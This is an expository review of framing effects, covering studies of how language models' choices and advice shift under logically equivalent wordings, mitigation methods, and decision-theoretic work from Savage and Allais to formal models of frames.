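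A low score is just as hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues' formula compares gains with losses with the options in a fixed order. A model that always took the first option, regardless of gains or losses, would have p(gain) = p(loss) = 1 and score zero. Since the conversational models were very sensitive to order, some of their apparent sensitivity to framing may be a preference for one position.

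Ge and colleagues could turn their questions into a direct test of framing effects by adding a starting sum. In one version, for example, a model could choose between winning 3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of winning 5,000. In the other, it would first receive 5,000 and then choose between losing 1,500 for sure and a 20% chance of losing all 5,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts with the same probabilities, so the model should make the same choice in each.

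### When the averages are equal

A model that maximises average payoff should pass that test, because it follows one of Tversky and Kahneman's two safeguards. Ge and colleagues' results are therefore indirect evidence that reasoning models would resist many framing effects.

However, comparing averages doesn't help when they are equal, as in the disease problem, so the wording can determine the choice. GPT-4 reached such a tie in Talboy and Fuller's test. None of Ge and colleagues' three pairs is a tie, so they don't show what a reasoning model would do in that case.

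*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes both ties and unequal pairs, and reports how often newer models took a gamble over a sure amount:

| Model | Gamble has higher average | Gamble has lower average | Averages equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
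| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

The first four models usually choose the option with the higher average, and lean towards the sure amount when the averages are equal. GPT-4o-mini, which had the largest gap after four cards, takes more than half of the gambles whose average is lower than the sure amount.

The smaller GPT-5 nano answered under three procedures. When the gamble's average outcome differed from the sure outcome, the model's rate of gambling varied by less than two percentage points between procedures. When the two were equal, the rate ranged from 14% to 44%. The mix of gambles may also have differed between procedures, and in a second study, which used only gambles that could win or lose, GPT-5 nano almost always refused the gamble when the two were equal. Still, the first result suggests that researchers should look for framing effects in reasoning models where the options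 are equal or nearly equal on average.

Tests of even newer models measure attitudes to risk rather than responses to equivalent wordings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro close to risk-neutral across different subjects, choosing the bet with the highest average value.

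## Language models giving advice and judgements under equivalent wordings

People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely list every payoff and probability. They mention a treatment that helps most patients, or a lawsuit they might lose, and ask what to do. Without those numbers, a model cannot compare average payoffs, so the wording may influence its answer more.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of attribute framing on ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They described a medicine tested on 100 patients and asked how a doctor would rate its efficacy from 1 to 7. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 trials that mentioned the 70 patients who improved, and 4 in all 11 trials that mentioned the 30 who did not. About 80 people, who each saw one version, gave average ratings of 5.2 for the first and 4.6 for the second.

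ChatGPT's larger drop does not mean it was more sensitive than people. It answered in whole numbers, so a slight shift near the boundary between 4 and 5 could have changed every answer. Eleven identical answers to one prompt are also not much more informative than one.

Suri and colleagues argue that a language model has no aversion to losses, so patterns in language may be enough to produce a framing effect, perhaps even in people. But those patterns could include sensible inferences from a speaker's choice of words, like those Sher and McKenzie studied in people.

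### The same probability in 240 decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested advice on a much larger scale. They used GPT-5 to draft 288 scenarios, then selected and edited 240, with 60 each about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's start-up. In the gain wording, the user says the investment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive financial outcome. In the loss wording, the user says it has a 40% chance of not doing so. A neutral version gives "the estimated probability of a positive outcome". Each scenario appears with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) in all three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts.

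Seven models had to recommend yes, no or uncertain. This produced 6,644 groups in which a model gave valid answers to all three wordings of a scenario at one probability. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of them, or 32.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 34.4%):

| Change from gain to loss wording | Groups | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 | 60% |
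| Yes to uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| Other changes involving uncertain | 129 | 6% |
| Between yes and no | 42 | 2% |

The advice switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of groups. Most changes made the advice one step less favourable under loss wording, rather than two.

The "uncertain" option makes these results more informative than a forced choice, which would hide a lack of preference. The user does not say how much the start-up might return, so a careful adviser could reasonably have no view about the investment. With this option available, a model rarely gave opposite recommendations for the same decision. More often, the wording determined whether it made a definite recommendation at all. That still matters to users, because two people with the same prospects could receive either a clear warning or no recommendation, depending on the wording.

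The size of the effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes–no reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
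| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini raises the overall figure considerably. The other six models average about 27%.

Wording affected risk ratings most when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised the average rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. A large stated probability may prompt a definite answer, which would also help to explain why "uncertain" so often became "no". The models' ratings of their own confidence mostly fit this explanation. At a 20% chance of success, confidence was 0.79 points higher when the prompt gave the 80% chance of failure instead. At an 80% chance of success, confidence was slightly higher under gain wording. At 60%, however, confidence was still 0.19 points higher under loss wording, even though gain wording stated the larger probability.

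The written explanations also changed with the wording. Three annotators compared 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced which. They judged that responses to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). The annotators agreed only moderately, but the difference in risk matches the models' own ratings.

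### Comparing wording with ordinary variation

To measure ordinary variation between runs, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each prompt to three models three times. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, even at temperature 0. Answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, so ordinary variation explains only a small part of the effect.

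The conversational style made little difference overall. For the same 32 scenarios, the original prompts produced changes in 36.8% of matched pairs and the conversational ones in 34.2%.

Results for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of groups in the full benchmark, but in only 14.1% of pairs in the conversational test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The conversational test used fewer scenarios as well as a different style, so either difference could explain the changes. The full benchmark's ranking is a poor guide to which model will be most consistent with a real user.

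### Why reasoning models changed their advice

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendations about a third of the time in the full benchmark, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which is closely related to GPT-5, had chosen very consistently between gambles. This is probably partly because a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated amounts, but not of the start-up, since the user gives no possible return. A model can correctly convert a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success and still have no rule for deciding whether 60% is enough.

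The three possible answers also make small shifts visible. If a model is close to the boundary between "uncertain" and "no", a slight change in how it assesses the risk can change its recommendation, much as it can change a choice between two gambles with the same expected value.

The models may also have changed their answers because they had too few tokens to reason with. Zhang and colleagues limited most of them to 1,500 tokens per response, but gave Qwen3-VL 8,192 because it produced a long visible chain of reasoning. Qwen3-VL changed its answers least often. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within two percentage points of its rate under the shorter limit, and more than 99% of all requests produced a valid answer, so the limit rarely cut an answer off. Varying the limit for a single model would test this explanation.

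### What a user's choice of words may reveal

The gain and loss wordings in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are logically equivalent, but they may not be information equivalent. Someone who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may already be reluctant to take it. A doctor hearing this from a patient might sensibly give more weight to the reasons for refusing. If models respond to the same hint, some of the changes in their advice between wordings are reasonable.

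Zhang and colleagues did not test the information leakage explanation, although they acknowledge that advice may justifiably vary when a user's preferences are unclear. A researcher could test it by telling the model that a computer had chosen the wording at random, or by stating the user's attitude to the treatment in both versions. If the model had been inferring that attitude from the wording, its recommendations should then differ less between versions. If they differed just as much, information leakage would be a poor explanation.

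### One game, two stories

A description can also change the story around a decision while leaving the payoffs alone. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which three models played four two-player games. In one story, the players were chief executives at a business meeting. In the other, they were friends aiming for a compromise. Each model made 300 choices in each game under each story. The table gives how often it cooperated, using rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read off the published charts:

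| Game | GPT-3.5, business / friends | GPT-4, business / friends | Llama 2, business / friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% / 32% | 0% / 99% | 3% / 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% / 34% | 0% / 99% | 14% / 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% / 34% | 82% / 100% | 57% / 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% / 43% | 100% / 100% | 86% / 100% |

The friends' story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report an increase of 31 points because they reduced every difference by 30% as a precaution.

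People also cooperate at different rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether an experimenter presents it as a community game or a market game. This need not violate description invariance, because the story can change what a player values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who cares only about their own payoff should defect in both stories, but a player who also cares about a friend's payoff may have good reason to cooperate.

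The story can also change what a player expects the other to do. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best response to cooperation, so it makes sense to cooperate more readily with a friend. But in Snowdrift, a selfish player who expects cooperation should defect, yet GPT-4 went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. Expecting a friend to cooperate cannot explain that change, though concern for the friend or the stated aim of compromise could.

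Prisoner's Delight is the cleanest test of the four because cooperating pays more whatever the other player does and also helps the other player, so neither self-interest nor friendship is a reason to defect. GPT-4 cooperated every time under both stories. GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time in the business story and 43% in the friends' story, so its choices depended on the story even though cooperating was best in both. These low rates suggest that it had not worked out the game in either story.

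### Yes-or-no questions and false premises

Some benchmarks for framing compare questions that have different correct answers. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, gave nine open models questions about legal, medical and financial cases. One case concerns a person who wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category for the case is "courts", and the questions include:

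- whether this is a courts question (yes)
- whether it is correct that this is not a courts question (no)
- whether this is a consumer question (no)
- whether this is a courts question because the person is unhappy with a shop that closed (no)

All four questions are about the same facts, but they are not equivalent wordings of one question. The last also contains a false premise. A model that answers "yes" to it has chosen the right category but accepted the wrong reason, which Kim and colleagues count as an error.

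In Kim and colleagues' tests, no model answered every yes-or-no question correctly for even one case, although the models answered 52% to 61% of the individual questions correctly. A model can fail a case under this strict score because it is inconsistent or because it doesn't know the right category. For example, a model that always put the small claim in the consumer category would be consistent and still score zero on that case. When asked a neutral multiple-choice question, the models chose the right category only 55% to 62% of the time, so ignorance alone would make them fail many cases.

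The yes-or-no questions do reveal one form of inconsistency. A model should reverse its answer when a question about a case's category is negated, but several models tended to answer "yes" to both versions. Mistral 7B got all the questions whose correct answer was "yes" right in 31% of cases, but it never got all the "no" questions right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19% and 0.3%. Two models from the Phi family were slightly better at the "no" questions. A model with a strong tendency to agree could tell one person that a contract is valid and another that it is invalid, depending on whether they asked if it was valid or invalid.

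This tendency may come partly from an ambiguity in English. If someone asks "This is not a courts question, correct?", the answer "no" can mean either that the statement is wrong or that the case is not a courts question. Asking models to answer "courts" or "not courts" would remove the ambiguity.

Kim and colleagues also found that models follow suggestions. In the multiple-choice format, Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time when the question named the correct category, but only 28% when it named a wrong one. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%. Naming a category can be evidence about the case, because the person asking may know something about it. These figures therefore measure how much a model relies on a suggestion, not whether it treats equivalent descriptions alike.

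### When a new frame changes the facts

FRAGILE, a benchmark from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, has a similar problem with equivalence. It contains more than 24,000 moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, each with two options. Hwang and colleagues used language models to rewrite the scenarios or options in three ways, by emphasising a particular value, by describing consequences as near or distant, or by making an option more vivid. They also measured how often ordinary paraphrases changed a model's choice:

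| What the rewriting changed | Llama 3.1 8B, reframed / paraphrased | Mistral 7B, reframed / paraphrased | Qwen2.5 7B, reframed / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Timing | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Hwang and colleagues describe these versions as factually equivalent, but two of their own examples do not appear to be. In one, the original option spends public money on a community's "immediate needs", while the reframed option spends it on "enduring needs", which is a different policy. In the other, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster, and the reframed version adds that this is the only way to prevent it. Both examples received the highest possible quality score.

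The quality check could not catch all such changes. Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score how well each version preserved the facts, but told it to treat a shift in timing as framing, not as a change of fact. The human annotators who validated these scores used the same criteria. High scores therefore show that the rewriting followed the benchmark's rules, but the two versions may still describe different decisions.

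Changing the timing had its largest effect in medical emergencies, where all three models changed their choice in more than half of cases, compared with 12% to 42% after a paraphrase. But someone deciding which patient to treat first should care whether the benefits come this week or in several months. By contrast, making an option more vivid, which usually changes its content least, had no more effect than a paraphrase.

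### Inconsistent human ratings

Models could learn framing effects from the text they imitate, as Suri and colleagues suggest, or from later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people judge the same content differently when its wording changes, the first model could learn to do the same.

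Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such inconsistencies in existing data. In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons for these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request to manipulate boron levels and suppress automatic shutdown.

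The wording may not explain all of these differences. In another set of ratings, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues had no repeated ratings of identical prompts in the harm data, so they could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation in the way Zhang and colleagues did for models. Three pairs are also too few to show how common the problem is.

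Random inconsistency would mostly average out over many ratings. To teach a model a framing effect, raters would have to respond to wording in a similar way, for example by favouring cautious advice whenever a user mentions failure. Ghafouri and colleagues did find a systematic tendency for less consistent raters to judge prompts less harmful. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But they leave open whether removing those raters would improve a trained model, and do not connect the ratings to any model's framing effect.

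### Rewriting the question

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to make advice more consistent, drawing partly on DeFrame, a method by Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) for reducing models' sensitivity to framing. One was an instruction to identify the probabilities of success and failure and to ignore whether the user had described the outcome positively or negatively. The other, probability canonicalization, replaced the user's statement with a standard sentence that gives both probabilities. The results come from the 32 scenarios and three models that they had used to measure ordinary variation:

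| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompt | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| With both probabilities in a standard sentence | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The measured effect nearly disappears under canonicalization because both framings are rewritten as the same sentence. The model receives the same prompt whether a user mentions a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, so even a model that was extremely sensitive to wording would pass this test. The remaining 6.7% is variation between runs, close to the 7.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured for identical prompts.

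The method could still be useful. It is a canonical representation of the kind Tversky and Kahneman described, and software could apply it before a question reaches the model. Recognising what to rewrite is the difficult part. Each prompt in the experiment had a marked place for the probability, whereas a real user might write that a treatment "usually works" or leave the probability out. Someone must also choose the standard sentence. Zhang and colleagues always put success first, so their results do not show whether putting failure first would lead to different advice.

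The instruction is a better test of whether a model can ignore the wording by itself, and it removed only about a third of the changes. The response format may have limited its benefit, because the models had to give their recommendation before their explanation. A model that did not reason beforehand had nowhere to write down the two probabilities first.

Zhang and colleagues point out that advice can be consistent across wordings and still be bad. If a user's wording reveals how they feel about a risk, rewriting it removes information a good adviser would want. Asking the user directly would preserve that information without making the advice depend on a guess.

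### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also intervene inside an open model. At each layer, the model represents its input text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, or removing part of the state, can change the answer without further training.

Hwang and colleagues' method, VALIGN, does both. They first ask the model which values guide its decisions and extract a direction, w, from its hidden state. They then compare hidden states for different versions of the same scenario and find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, that vary most with timing and vividness. When the model makes a choice, they change its hidden state h in two steps:

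h* = h + α · w

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ

The number α controls how strongly the first step pushes the model towards its stated values. The second step removes any component along the four directions. For example, removing the horizontal component from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A short instruction to rely on core values accompanies both steps.

VALIGN reduced the share of changed choices from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. But FRAGILE often changes relevant facts, so some of these reductions may make decisions worse. For example, a model that no longer responds to timing will choose more consistently between two patients, even when one needs help sooner.

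Simpler remedies appeared to make the problem worse. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the share of changed choices to between 51% and 53%, and asking them to reason first also raised it. A model that chose at random between two options would change its answer about half the time, so the instruction to be objective may have made the choices erratic rather than more sensitive to framing. The test of reasoning was also weak because it allowed only 150 tokens.

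Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used a related method against several kinds of bias. They list framing as one of these, but their experiments for the group that includes it varied the order of two options instead of using gain and loss wording. Changing the order also tests description invariance, and the model's choice depended on order in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B.

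To reduce these biases, Huang and colleagues compared the hidden states produced by prompts that encouraged a bias with those produced by prompts that discouraged it. They then subtracted the average difference from the model's hidden states while it was answering. Across all the biases, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of other abilities. Qwen lost 10.8 points when the subtraction targeted the group of biases that includes order effects, and 19.0 points when it targeted errors in judging probabilities.

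The method probably does not target a specific bias. Subtracting a learned direction worked only 1.6% better than subtracting a random one, and a direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Almost any disturbance to the hidden state may be enough to disrupt a tendency such as favouring the first option. In Qwen, the same disturbance also damaged useful abilities.

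## What decision theories say about choosing a frame

Zhang and colleagues made models' advice consistent by rewriting every question as one standard sentence, but they had to choose the sentence themselves. Decision theorists must also choose a description when they write a decision down as acts, states and outcomes. In 1952, a new description of a choice made Leonard Savage reverse one of his preferences.

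### Savage's hundred tickets

At a conference in Paris, Savage presented axioms for a version of expected utility theory in which probabilities are the chooser's own degrees of belief. Over lunch, Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives them with prizes in dollars:

- Gamble 1, $500,000 for certain, or Gamble 2, a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
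- Gamble 3, an 11% chance of $500,000, or Gamble 4, a 10% chance of $2,500,000

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. No utility function allows both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 1 requires

0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000)

and preferring Gamble 4 requires the opposite. The author of the axioms had broken them.

He then wrote the four gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

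| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he ignored them. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices therefore depend only on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 4 still attracted him, but he regarded his original preference for it as an error.

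Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because it seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Similarly, people's willingness to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator depended on the price they compared the saving with. Savage does not explain why the price of the radio alone is the right comparison.

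### What gave the table its authority

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, look for a mistake in how Savage formed his first preference and find none of the usual kind. Allais had stated every prize and probability, and in Savage's own theory nothing else about a gamble matters. They conclude that Savage endorsed his new preference because he approved of the frame in which he formed it. Savage's theory starts from tables of acts and states and derives probabilities from preferences, so his approval is easy to understand. But someone who is happy to think in probabilities from the start is given no reason to change.

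The table also settles something that Allais left open, namely which tickets win under each gamble. Gambles 3 and 4 could equally well look like this:

| | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–21 | Tickets 22–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The chances are the same as before. If we ignore the tickets on which both gambles pay nothing, 21 now remain. Gamble 3 wins on 11 of them, and Gamble 4 wins five times as much on the other 10. There is no sure $500,000 to give up, and someone looking at this table might well keep Gamble 4. Savage's axioms require the same preference under both arrangements, but they don't determine which arrangement to consult. Someone who trusted this table could restore consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

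A defender of Savage's table can say that only one ticket will be drawn, and that if it is one of the last 89, the choice between the gambles makes no difference. That is a good reason to ignore those tickets for anyone who accepts cancellation, but Allais was challenging that principle.

Savage does not claim that logic alone compelled him to change his preference. As Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct his argument, it gave him a new preference for Gamble 3 while he still had his old one for Gamble 4. He had to drop one, but the argument did not determine which, so another person could follow every step and drop the new preference instead. Slovic and Tversky tested something close to this in 1974 with 29 people. The 59% who made Allais's choices read Savage's argument, attributed to "Dr S", and the rest read an argument for Allais's choices, attributed to "Dr A". Most people in both groups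 kept their original answers. Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive, but 29 people are too few to show which argument is generally more convincing.

Tversky and Kahneman trace their concept of framing to this episode and to a similar reworking of Allais's problem by the statistician Howard Raiffa.

### Small worlds

Savage knew that his theory had to start from a description of the decision. His first example is a cook finishing an omelette, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The acts are breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, breaking it into a saucer to inspect it, and throwing it away. The states are "good" and "rotten". If the cook isn't sure that one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage splits each state in two, according to whether it would. If the cook would have to decide what else to eat after spoiling the omelette,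 Savage replaces the first act with two, "break it into the bowl and have toast if that goes wrong" and "break it into the bowl and go out if that goes wrong".

Taken to its limit, Savage's theory would have a person choose one plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous". He says people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess this way. Instead, they pick out a small world, a simplified problem with a few states and outcomes, and apply the theory there. He writes that he is "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and that the selection may be a matter of judgement and experience. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore complains that modern followers of Savage treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, although Savage restricted it to small worlds.

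A badly chosen small world can give wrong answers without any visible inconsistency. In Savage's example, Jones is considering a convertible, and the small world treats the car as a single outcome with a fixed value. Like other small-world outcomes, the car is really a gamble, because its value depends on things the small world leaves out, such as whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

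Suppose that Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely, and that the car is worth 30 units to him in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is dry is worth 15 to him, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is wet is worth 5. An adviser who treats the car as one outcome with one value can explain this difference only by supposing that Jones thinks a dry summer is three times as likely as a wet one. Savage derives the general formula for the probability Q that such an adviser would infer for an event B, when the two prizes are a car and nothing:

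Q(B) = P(B) · (average value of the car if B happens) / (average value of the car)

Here this gives a dry summer a probability of 0.5 · 30/20 = 0.75, although Jones's own probability is 0.5. If the adviser then recommends a bet that wins $1 in a dry summer and loses $2 in a wet one, the bet will appear to gain 25 cents on average, but by Jones's own probabilities it loses 50 cents on average.

Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies his axioms but might give the wrong probabilities. Checking the axioms within the small world cannot reveal such an error. That requires comparing the small world with the full problem, or "grand world", which Savage admits means taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thought the danger was remote in practice, and for an ordinary raffle he was surely right, because a prize's value rarely depends on which number wins it.

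Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016) treats the small-world problem in Savage's theory as a case of framing, because dividing the same future into different states can change the probabilities. He adds that these framing effects are rational if Savage's theory is a valid guide to rational choice. That seems too generous, because Savage counts a small world as fully satisfactory only if it agrees with the grand world. An adviser whose small world gives the wrong probabilities has therefore made a mistake by Savage's standard, even if nobody can detect it.

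The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by building agreement between coarse and fine descriptions into his theory. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(Xᵢ | A) · V(A and Xᵢ)

for any set of possibilities Xᵢ of which exactly one must be true. Owning the convertible has a value of 0.5 · 30 + 0.5 · 10 = 20, whether or not the description mentions the weather. Grüne-Yanoff reports that decision theorists commonly see this as an advantage over Savage. But someone who thinks only of "owning a convertible" will reach 20 only if they have already taken the weather into account. Jeffrey's formula states how a consistent person's values fit together across descriptions. It is no help in deciding which possibilities to think about.

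### What the experiments add

Savage left the choice of description to judgement, and prospect theory assigns it to a framing phase. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that their account of this phase was necessarily informal and incomplete, because framing depends on language, context and how the options appear on the page.

Their experiments show that this unmodelled step changes what people choose. A theory of behaviour that takes the description as given therefore has a serious gap, because it cannot predict the share of people who choose the sure programme in the disease problem unless someone adds an account of how people read the problem.

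The results are less informative about how people ought to choose. The percentages in the disease problem do not show which programme is better. Similarly, neither the popularity of Gamble 4 in Allais's version nor its unpopularity in Savage's table would settle whether it is the right choice.

Problems with a dominated option, such as the marble lotteries, are an exception. There is good reason to call the table with merged colours misleading, because it hides an advantage that anyone who wants more money would care about. But that judgement rests on the principle of dominance, and the experiment only measures how often people violate it.

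### Models that include the frame

Economists and philosophers have since built frames into formal models. The simplest approach, in Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f)* (2008), describes each choice by the set of available options A and a frame f, which is any observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A choice function c(A, f) then gives the option the person picks.

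One of their examples is a person who goes down a list and takes the first option that meets some threshold, or the last option if none is good enough. Suppose a tenant will accept any flat scoring at least 7, and the available flats score 8 and 9. The tenant takes whichever is listed first. Reordering the list changes f, but the options and the tenant's standards stay the same.

The notation can also describe the disease problem, where c gives the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die", but it only records that result. Salant and Rubinstein show that without further restrictions, any pattern of choices from the available sets fits some function of this kind. They also warn that someone must decide beforehand that f is irrelevant. For example, c(A, f) can describe a matchmaker who picks different men for different women, with the woman as f, but the matchmaker is responding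 to a real difference between the women.

In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) model descriptions of events by giving a person a separate preference for each partition of the states, which is a way of dividing all the possibilities into a list of events. Each event has a weight, and the person's belief in a listed event is its weight divided by the total weight of all the listed events.

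Suppose an insurance policy pays $1,000 if the buyer goes into hospital. If "hospital" has a weight of 1 and "no hospital" a weight of 9, the buyer thinks the chance of a payment is 10%. If the seller instead lists "hospital because of illness" and "hospital because of an accident" separately, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the believed chance rises to 1.4/10.4, or about 13%. A buyer who values the policy at its average payment would then pay about $135 for it instead of $100. Listing the two causes separately would make no difference if their weights added up to 1. Tversky and Kahneman explained the marble lotteries in a similar way. Ahn and Ergin suggest that their model may also describe people who fail to foresee some possibilities until someone mentions them.

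The economist Barton Lipman attributes framing effects to incomplete logical reasoning. His agents may not notice that two statements are equivalent, and he represents this by letting them consider impossible states, such as one in which a programme saves exactly 200 of the 600 people but does not let 400 die. Someone who gives that state some probability can maximise expected utility and still value the two descriptions differently, because to them the descriptions refer to different acts. This account fits people who have not worked out that saving exactly 200 means letting 400 die, but not people who accept that two versions differ only in wording and still defend answering them differently, as some of McKenzie and colleagues' participants did.

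Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Joseph Halpern assume even less. In their model, people choose among short programs such as "if the die shows an even number, take the $10 bet; otherwise take nothing". They derive the states and outcomes from a person's preferences among such programs. "If the die shows 2, 4 or 6, take the $10 bet; otherwise take nothing" is a different program, and the person has to value it equally only if they recognise that the two conditions are equivalent. The modeller still supplies the conditions and basic actions from which people can build programs, so part of the frame remains an input.

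In the philosophers Natalie Gold and Christian List's model, a description affects the order in which people consider things. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates it with someone who is disposed to accept both of these claims:

- It is not worth risking that no one will be saved.
- It is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death.

The two claims conflict in the disease problem, so whichever one the person considers first determines the choice and rules out the other. A text about saving lives brings up the first claim, and one about deaths brings up the second. The model explains why a person could sincerely defend either answer, but it doesn't determine which claim the person considers first.

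In each of these models, something outside the person's preferences supplies the wording, the list of events, the vocabulary or the order. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* contrasts its approach with Salant and Rubinstein's, but it too treats the frame as already fixed when the person chooses.

Igor Kopylov's models come closer to explaining where a frame comes from. UC Irvine's *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (2015) lets the list of events depend on the option a person is evaluating, the pair they are comparing or the whole set of available actions. Suppose a second insurance policy pays $1,000 for a hospital stay caused by illness and $999 for one caused by an accident. Its terms make the buyer think about the two causes separately. With the weights used above, the buyer values this policy at about $135 but a policy that pays $1,000 for either cause at only $100, and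 so would pay more for the worse policy. Kopylov accepts this kind of result and drops the axiom that forbids it. His models describe how options might create their own frames, but they don't show that people should adopt those frames.

Minardi and Savochkin (2016) look at how a person's preferences respond to new information and infer which possibilities the person distinguishes. This identifies the frame the person is using but doesn't show whether it is a good one.

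### Can a rule pick the frame?

A canonical representation would at least make choices consistent. In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox define a "transparent frame" for choices involving risk or time, prove that it is unique and give a procedure for constructing it. An experiment confirmed most of their predictions about how choices under risk shift between frames. Their definition addresses a weakness in Tversky and Kahneman's account, which had no measure of transparency apart from whether people chose correctly.

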